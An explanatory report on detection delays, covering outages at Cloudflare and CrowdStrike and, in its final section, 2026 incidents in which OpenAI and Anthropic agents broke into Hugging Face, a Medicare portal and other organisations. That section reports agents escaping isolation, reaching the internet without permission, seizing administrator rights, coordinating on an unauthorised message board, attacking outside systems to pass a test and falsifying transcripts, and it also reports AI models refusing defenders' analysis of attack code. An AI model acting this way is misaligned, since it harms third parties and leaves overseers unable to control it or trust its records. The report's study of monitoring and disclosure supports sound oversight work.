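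Some researchers at RAND would rather make AI harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the network of companies and facilities behind American AI more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurances instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if projects stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that a government committed to MAIM might even forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what it was doing and would have less reason to use missiles. The same weaknesses would let rivals steal the model, and criminals and terrorists with no interest in a balance of power could exploit them too.

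## Cloudflare, November 2025: a defence that failed across a whole network

A state watching a rival's AI project may have months to notice a change, but a company that filters web traffic has seconds or minutes, and its sensors may be on several continents. Such a distributed defence needs time to send messages between distant sites, to reach agreement among them, and to collect enough observations for a reliable alarm. People then have to work out what the alarm means. Failures at the security companies Cloudflare in 2025 and CrowdStrike in 2024 give an idea of how long each of these steps takes. Neither company was under attack, so the cases are evidence about diagnosis and repair, not about how well either defence would resist an attacker.

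### Distance and agreement

Light takes at least 50 milliseconds to carry a signal through optical fibre to a site 10,000 kilometres away, and an answer takes at least another 50 to come back. The delay is longer in practice because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds to it.

A site can warn the others in one trip across the network. It takes longer if the sites must agree before they act, for instance on whether to block a suspicious address everywhere. They may have seen different traffic, or an intruder may control one of them and make it send "block" to some sites and "allow" to others. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed in a 1980 paper that tolerating *f* compromised sites takes at least 3*f* + 1 sites in total.

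Counting replies shows why. If there are *n* sites and *f* of them may lie or stay silent, nobody can safely wait for more than *n* − *f* replies. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If all the shared members were liars, they could tell one group to block and the other to allow, and the groups would reach opposite decisions. To prevent this, *n* − 2*f* must be larger than *f*, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. For example, if one of three sites is a liar, it may be the only member that two groups of two share, but with four sites, any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest.

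In a typical scheme, one site proposes a decision, every site tells the others which proposal it received, and every site then confirms that enough of the others received the same one. These three rounds of messages take at least 150 milliseconds between sites 10,000 kilometres apart. That delay could matter against a program that does all its damage within a second, but for slower attacks it is much shorter than the time needed to be sure that an attack is happening.

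### How many observations an alarm needs

Suppose that 10% of logins to a service normally fail because people mistype their passwords, and that 20.7% fail when an attacker is guessing passwords. One failed login is weak evidence of an attack, so a standard method combines the evidence from many logins. It gives each login a score, the logarithm of how many times more likely that result is during an attack than in normal times. A failed login scores ln(0.207/0.1), or about +0.73, and a successful one scores ln(0.793/0.9), or about −0.13. The software keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches ln(*A*), where *A* is the average number of logins between false alarms that the defender will tolerate.

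In normal times the average score is below zero, so the total stays near the bottom. During the attack the average score is

*I* = 0.207 × 0.73 − 0.793 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05

This number, *I*, measures how strongly each observation separates an attack from normal traffic. The total climbs by about *I* per login, so the alarm takes about

ln(*A*) / *I*

observations. When *A* is large, no other rule with equally rare false alarms can be much quicker. With *A* at one million and *I* at 0.05, the alarm takes 13.8 / 0.05, or about 276 observations.

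If 20 sites each see one login a second and pool their data immediately, they collect 276 observations in 14 seconds. A site working alone needs 276 seconds. If the sites pool their data only once an hour, an attack that begins just after one report goes unnoticed for almost an hour. In this example the reporting schedule delays detection far more than the length of the cables does.

Making false alarms rarer adds little delay. With 20 sites, a million observations take about 14 hours. A defender who accepts only one false alarm a month needs an *A* of about 52 million, which lengthens the delay from 14 seconds to 18. Faint attacks lengthen the delay much more. If an attacker guesses passwords half as fast, so that about 15% of logins fail, the delay rises to about 50 seconds.

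These figures assume that the defender knows roughly what the attack looks like and that the attack affects every site. If it affects only one, normal logins from the other 19 dilute the failed ones, and an alarm based on the pooled data takes more than an hour to go off. That site's own alarm would still take less than five minutes, so it makes sense to run both. Pooling data could also let an intruder at one site mislead the others, although robust averaging can limit the damage.

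### The outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, blocking hostile requests and passing the rest on to the sites. It handles roughly 20% of the world's web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). One of its defences is a machine-learning model that scores every request on how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model uses a list of features, which are individual traits of a request. Cloudflare rebuilt the file containing this list every five minutes and sent it to every machine on the network so the model could keep up with new bots.

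In its report on the outage, Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a routine change in database permissions. The program that built the file asked the database for the names of certain columns without specifying which part of the database it meant. The change let it see a second, underlying set of the same columns, so the answer now contained duplicates. The software that read the file had set aside memory for 200 features, while the model normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software stopped with an error instead of ignoring the file. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, and its report doesn't explain the difference.)

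Visitors to many websites then saw an error page. Some customers still used an older version of the software, which kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who had told Cloudflare to block suspected bots therefore turned away many real visitors. The fault was in the file that supplied the model and in the program that loaded the file, not in the model itself.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
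|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' websites |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects a problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers begin to investigate |
| 13:05 | A bypass reduces the effect on two other services |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the cause |
| 14:24 | They stop making and sending new files, and an old one passes a test |
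| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The opening of the same report dates the first failures to 11:20, not 11:28. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, saw errors from about 11:30 and found them widespread within minutes.

### Three minutes to notice, two hours to understand

By Cloudflare's timeline, an automated system detected a problem three minutes after the first error. Engineers took another 126 minutes to identify the cause, and 53 more to get most traffic flowing. Diagnosis therefore took up more than two thirds of the three hours before the main recovery. Sending the old file around the world took no more than six minutes, so network speed hardly delayed the recovery.

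The engineers first suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic from many machines at once. They had some reason to, since a group of hijacked devices called Aisuru had recently launched several very large ones. Cloudflare's public status page also went down that morning, although it runs entirely on other companies' machines. This was a coincidence, but it looked to some of the team as if somebody was attacking both Cloudflare's network and the status page.

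The errors also came and went. Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually across the database, and only the parts they had already changed produced a bad file. Every five minutes the network received a new file, which was good or bad by chance, and it recovered whenever the file was good. The errors became constant once every part of the database had the change. A fault inside a company's own software rarely comes and goes like this. The engineers at ByteDance had the same trouble with faults that disappeared before anyone could tell what had fixed them.

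Introducing the change gradually should have contained the fault, but the affected part of the database was still producing a file for the entire network. The gradual introduction may also have made the fault harder to diagnose, because intermittent failures looked more like an attack than constant failure from the start would have.

The statistical formula helps to explain why detection was so much quicker than diagnosis. Failed requests are normally very rare at Cloudflare, so a sudden wave of them shows almost at once that something is broken. But the engineers also had to work out whether the cause was an attack or a fault of their own, and errors, slow responses and a missing status page fit both explanations about equally well. That made *I* close to zero for this question, so they could not answer it by watching the same symptoms for longer. They needed a different kind of observation,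 such as which part of the software was producing the errors.

They spent the first hour and a half on a storage service called Workers KV, which looked like the source but was failing because it depended on the broken software. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, which are sensible responses to an attack but could not fix an oversized file. They might have found the cause sooner by checking a list of recent changes, because somebody had changed a database permission only 23 minutes before the first error. But Cloudflare makes many changes every day, and a database permission is not an obvious reason for websites to fail.

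The incident does not show how Cloudflare would have coped with a real attacker, who could have changed methods when the engineers responded or caused a smaller failure that drew less attention. But stopping DDoS attacks is part of Cloudflare's business, and its engineers were expecting one, so they might have recognised a real attack faster than their own mistake.

Cloudflare's security also slowed its repairs. In Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, the company admits that access controls kept some of the team from the tools they needed. Other tools depended on services that were themselves down. Customers had a similar problem. The login page for changing their Cloudflare settings used Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had failed. Anyone who wasn't already logged in could not, for example, redirect their site's traffic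 around Cloudflare. (The plan gives the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes, nearly an hour less than the timeline above, and does not explain the shorter figure.)

Some customers improvised workarounds during the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency changes to traffic routing, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether anyone planned to undo these changes. A website that bypasses Cloudflare to get back online also loses its protection, and a forgotten workaround could leave the site exposed long after the outage.

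A fault that affects fewer people can take much longer to notice. In 2026 Cloudflare incorrectly assembled some of its security certificates, the files browsers use to confirm a site's identity, so some visitors could not connect. Tech Times reports that the error began on 31 May and that engineers identified it only in the early hours of 2 June. They fixed it on 3 June, but the same kind of fault returned two days later.

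### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 it sent out new detection rules that made Windows computers crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

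The rules made Falcon read past the end of a list in the computer's memory. *The 21st Field* (Tokar, 2026) explains that one component expected 21 inputs but the code supplying them provided a different number, a mismatch that had existed for months without causing harm. CrowdStrike had a program that checked new rules before release, but a bug in it let these through. The company also had some confidence in these rules because four earlier sets of the same type had worked.

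CrowdStrike removed its faulty file much faster than Cloudflare did, but its customers recovered much more slowly. As Tokar points out, CrowdStrike distributed the file for 78 minutes, but the outage lasted longer because computers that had already crashed did not recover when the company withdrew the file. Microsoft's early estimate was 8.5 million affected machines, less than 1% of those running Windows, though many of them ran important services. If the file spread evenly over the 78 minutes, it reached about 109,000 machines a minute, so withdrawing it after ten minutes would still have been too late for more than a million.

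Cloudflare could replace a file on its own machines remotely, whereas CrowdStrike's customers often had to reset computers one at a time. According to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, Delta Air Lines cancelled 5,000 flights and reset 40,000 servers by hand. The CrowdStrike outage cost affected companies an estimated $5.4 billion in total.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the faulty update. These figures cover all Windows sensors, including those that had never crashed, although ITPro treats the 97% as a share of the affected machines. If a third of the sensors had crashed, for example, the missing 3% would be 9% of the affected machines. The real proportion does not appear to be public.

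### Fast and staged updates

Both companies already knew how to release changes safely. Cloudflare releases software updates first to its own employees' traffic and then to growing shares of its customers, and its systems can undo a release automatically if they detect a problem. CrowdStrike tested new versions of Falcon on itself and then on early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But neither company applied these stages to the files that specified what its software should look for. They treated those files as data, not code, and wanted to distribute them everywhere quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

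Fast distribution spreads a faulty update as quickly as a good one. If a company sends an update to 1% of its machines and waits an hour before sending it to the rest, a fault that appears in that hour can harm only that 1%. But if the update protects against a new attack, the other 99% remain unprotected for that hour.

Which is worse depends on the numbers. Suppose that one update in 1,000 is faulty and that a faulty one puts each machine out of action for ten hours. Sending updates everywhere at once then costs each machine an average of 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, per update. Suppose also that a break-in costs 100 hours. An hour's wait does more harm than good only if the chance of a break-in during that hour, of the sort the update would have prevented, is greater than

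0.01 / 100 = 1 in 10,000

Most routine updates probably fall below that, but an urgent update against a flaw that attackers are already exploiting may not. The calculation also understates the case for releasing updates in stages, because a failure on every machine at once leaves no working machines to take over. Neither company's account of its outage gives the number of attacks that fast updates had stopped, so an outsider can't put real figures into the formula.

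The first stage can be short if the fault is obvious. A file that crashes every machine it reaches can be detected in seconds. For a file that only raises the share of failed requests from 0.1% to 0.2%, the earlier formula gives about 36,000 requests before an alarm, with the same *A* of one million. One server handling 1,000 requests a second would reach that number in 36 seconds. The first stage would still miss faults that take days to appear or that affect only an unusual kind of customer.

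A second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, shows how hard it is to reserve a fast route for emergencies. The company was protecting customers against a critical flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers introduced the main change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they switched it off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic began to fail.

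| | Cloudflare, November 2025 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the faulty file or change | Recognise new bots | Gather data on possible new attack methods | Switch off a testing tool |
| From first errors or release to withdrawal | 2 hours 56 minutes | 78 minutes | 24 minutes |
| From withdrawal to full recovery | 2 hours 42 minutes | Days, and weeks for some customers | 1 minute |

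In December, the engineers had thought the dangerous step was harmless. After the November failure, the company had promised to roll out such changes in stages, but it hadn't finished the work. The December fault was easier to diagnose than November's, perhaps because it began about a minute after a deliberate change and did not come and go.

Cloudflare now says that instant worldwide changes are often useful but rarely necessary. Its *Code Orange* update of May 2026 reports that the company now releases most of its internal settings in stages, with automatic checks and reversal. It also gave engineers backup access to 18 important services and practised using it in an exercise with more than 200 staff. Cloudflare claims that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems caught it. That seems plausible for a fault that stops requests outright, but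 it is the company's own assessment.

CrowdStrike promised to release its detection rules in similar stages and give customers more control over when they receive them. Its shareholders had sued, accusing it of inadequate testing and, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, of rushing out untested updates for profit. The judge dismissed the suit, in part because the shareholders had shown no plausible motive for fraud. Delta's separate case was still going on.

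Defenders are still under pressure to act quickly. In November 2026, after further outages, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials had warned that hurrying to fix software flaws can itself cause downtime. Lohn lists defenders' need for reliability as one of the attackers' advantages. An attacker may be satisfied with a program that crashes on half its targets, but an update that crashes even 1% of customers' machines is a disaster for a security company.

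### When automatic responses make things worse

Automatic responses avoid waiting for a person, and they work well when the fault is local. When hardware failed at Cloudflare's Dallas data centre on 6 June 2026, the network sent most of the traffic to other sites, and the company dealt with the problem in 20 minutes, according to Tech Times. The other sites could help because they were working normally, but in the November 2025 outage every site had received the same bad file.

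Moving traffic can also spread a failure. The Israeli news site ynet's *אחרי 18 שעות של כאוס* describes an outage of more than 18 hours at Microsoft in November 2026 that disrupted email and video calls in dozens of countries. The outage also affected logins at AI companies that rely on Microsoft to verify users, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The article appeared before any official report, so its explanation is provisional. It attributes the outage to a settings change that made part of the mail servers' software use all their processing power. Automatic health checks found these servers unresponsive, removed them and sent their traffic to neighbouring servers, which then failed as well.

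In such a collapse, each server that drops out adds to the load on the rest. If ten servers each run at 80% of capacity and two drop out, the other eight run at 100%. If a third drops out, the remaining seven have more work than they can do. Microsoft's engineers first suspected a surge in traffic, but they used their monitoring data to rule that out within an hour. But when they restarted a server, the backlog of waiting requests overwhelmed it again. They made progress only after changing the component that directed the traffic and adding new servers.

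Cloudflare had a milder version of the same problem. After it restored the feature file on 18 November, a backlog of login attempts slowed its customers' settings page until about 15:30.

A system can also keep running with reduced function when it receives a bad file. Cloudflare's software now rejects a file it cannot read and keeps using the previous one. If there is no previous file, the bot detector lets traffic through without a reliable score. Engineers call this failing open, as opposed to failing closed, where a broken detector blocks everything. If the software had worked this way in November 2025, most customers would probably have noticed nothing, and the bot detector would have run for a few hours on a slightly outdated list.

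Keeping an old file works well after an accident, but failing open could help an attacker. Someone who deliberately corrupted the file could switch off the bot detector without causing an outage, and without customer complaints, engineers might take longer to notice. An alarm for every rejected file would reduce that risk. Cloudflare said in December 2025 that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. A news site might prefer to stay online with weaker protection, while a bank might rather show an error page than let unchecked traffic reach its accounts.

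## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026: how long detection took

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several organisations, and for days or months nobody noticed, or nobody knew whose agents they were. The agents belonged to AI companies that were testing or training them and had not intended any break-in. By contrast, during the outage of November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attacker who did not exist.

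Four dates matter in each case: when the agent broke in, when the victim discovered it, when the operator (the company running the agent) recognised the agent as its own, and when somebody told the victim or the public. Discovery and attribution depend on evidence, but disclosure is a decision that can take months even at a company with excellent monitoring.

### Hugging Face: discovery within three days, attribution after nine

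Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards and was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August report on the incident, the company had tried to keep the agents off the internet. Some reached it anyway on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for anything that would help them pass the test.

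The agents first obtained internal data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access. The company therefore noticed the break-in within about 58 hours of the first data access. It may have noticed much sooner, but its first public statement does not give the hour.

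Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI software that sorts security alerts with connecting several of them. The later technical timeline is less flattering. noze reports that several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but that nobody raised their priority enough or connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the software made the connection late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend caused a delay, although the company does not say so.

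Hugging Face had already told the police when it announced the break-in on 16 July, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then realised both companies were investigating the same incident. It announced this on 21 July.

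Attribution took nine days from the first break-in, seven of them after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. Each company held evidence that meant little without the other's. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, though OpenAI does not say when. If Hugging Face had the name by 17 July, when OpenAI got in touch, a direct question might have led to attribution three days earlier.

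### Warnings that somebody read

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Unknown |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run probing the research network and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
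| 5 July | Agents with administrator rights over an internal software store, which had gone down under their traffic | Staff took the store offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts belonging to the same software store | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

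The alert of 27 June is the most instructive, because the monitoring worked. Investigators correctly traced the activity to agents that were talking to one another and using the software store to reach other parts of the network, but decided to let it continue. OpenAI calls cheating on tests a common problem in training, and staff who see it often may have mistaken the beginnings of an attack for another example.

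Communication was also a problem, and more sensors would not have solved it. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, according to OpenAI, although responders had found it more than a week earlier.

The delay in recognising the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. The May and June warnings came before the break-in, so they were missed chances to prevent it, and counting from 26 May would wrongly put the detection delay at 55 days.

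### What 1,200 agents mean for a reviewer

OpenAI gave access to its records to two researchers from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

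That is an average of about 580 items an hour. A person who spent 30 seconds on each could read 120 an hour, so keeping up would have taken five people reading around the clock, or 15 people working eight-hour shifts. One person reading them afterwards would have needed about 15 working weeks. METR also found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. Much of that context was in the transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. METR had about 1,300 of these, all extremely long.

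Volume is a bigger obstacle to understanding an attack than to noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so each of the 70,000 items was evidence that the isolation had failed. A program could have raised an alarm at the first message, regardless of its content. Somebody had to read further to find out that hundreds of agents were attacking another company and which company it was.

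METR's reviewers had AI models do most of the reading. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check properly. One model missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models involved in the attack and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied but could not rule that out.

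The records were not entirely reliable either. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, and METR's data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed. Thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful ones, according to the company's technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Under the formula for detection delay, such weak signals lengthen the wait for an alarm. Some of the records came from an outside machine the agents had been using, which Hugging Face reached only while it was stopping the attack.

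Hugging Face also used AI for its analysis, which it says took hours instead of days. But its first choices, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, refused much of the work because it involved real attack code, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. It now advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. It is unclear how long the refusals delayed the analysis.

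### The Medicare portal: unread logs, then a decision to wait

In June, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines for an internal test entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and viewed non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

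Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed it might never have come to light if the company had not reported it. Documents the government released on 23 November show most of what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out by date.

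| Step | Time taken | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Nobody had reviewed the logs for this kind of behaviour |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | At least 29 days | OpenAI was checking the facts |
| From the email to the agency's first look at it | Nearly 36 hours | OpenAI had used an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day |
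| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Officials were slow to pass the news on |

The agent broke in early on 19 June, Australian time, and the email arrived early on 10 September, 83 days later. The usual figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the US date. OpenAI found the incident only because the Hugging Face affair had led it to search the records of billions of earlier agent runs. Evidence had existed since June, but it went unnoticed for up to 54 days because nobody was reading the logs.

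The next 29 days of delay came after the break-in had been detected. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI told the government it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But the agency was still confirming the flaw on 14 September, so anyone else who found it could presumably have used it while OpenAI investigated. Kwon told the Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was better to inform people early, even with partial information.

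With Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI shared its evidence on the day it made the connection. This case may be a poor guide to OpenAI's general policy, because OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to make the connection, and Hugging Face had already gone public.

### The other known cases

In the table, attribution means that the operator recognised its own agent.

| Case | Break-in | Discovery by the victim | Attribution | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
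|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June, US time | Only after OpenAI's email | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's case | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed in September |

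Anthropic disclosed its three cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The earliest happened in April, between 91 and 120 days before the disclosure. The dates for Google's case are provisional, but if they are right, between 93 and 152 days passed from break-in to public disclosure. These totals cannot be split into time spent finding the break-ins and time spent deciding what to say, so neither case is good evidence that detection was slow.

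The difference in detection time between Hugging Face and Services Australia may come partly from the attacks themselves. Thousands of actions over several days leave more traces than one agent's visit to an old statistics website. But Hugging Face is also a technology company that uses AI to monitor its systems, while Services Australia was running a dated portal. Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

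Known cases also make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out break-ins that nobody has found yet. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, Information Age reports. The company was still using about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the review goes back to November 2025. Any break-in from that month found in October 2026 would have gone unrecognised for nearly a year. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

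### What has changed since

OpenAI is extending software that reads its agents' written reasoning and actions to all work in which a model can use tools. The software is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause would then come within about an hour, whereas on 19 July it took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. The company is also building a way to stop all tests of a given kind at once, and it has promised to define who may order a pause.

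OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after studying the incident closely, and a new attack may look different. Staff also have to respond correctly to an alert. Those who handled the 27 June alert understood much of what they saw, and they might still have called it a false alarm under the new rule.

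False alarms may be the harder problem. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were 30,000 and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would have 30 false alarms to check, which would take 15 hours at half an hour each. Staff who get used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days OpenAI spent checking facts, but none of the 54 days before that. If the deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, a company that does not read its logs will have no incidents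 to report. To shorten the whole delay, a law would also have to set a deadline for companies to review what their agents have done.
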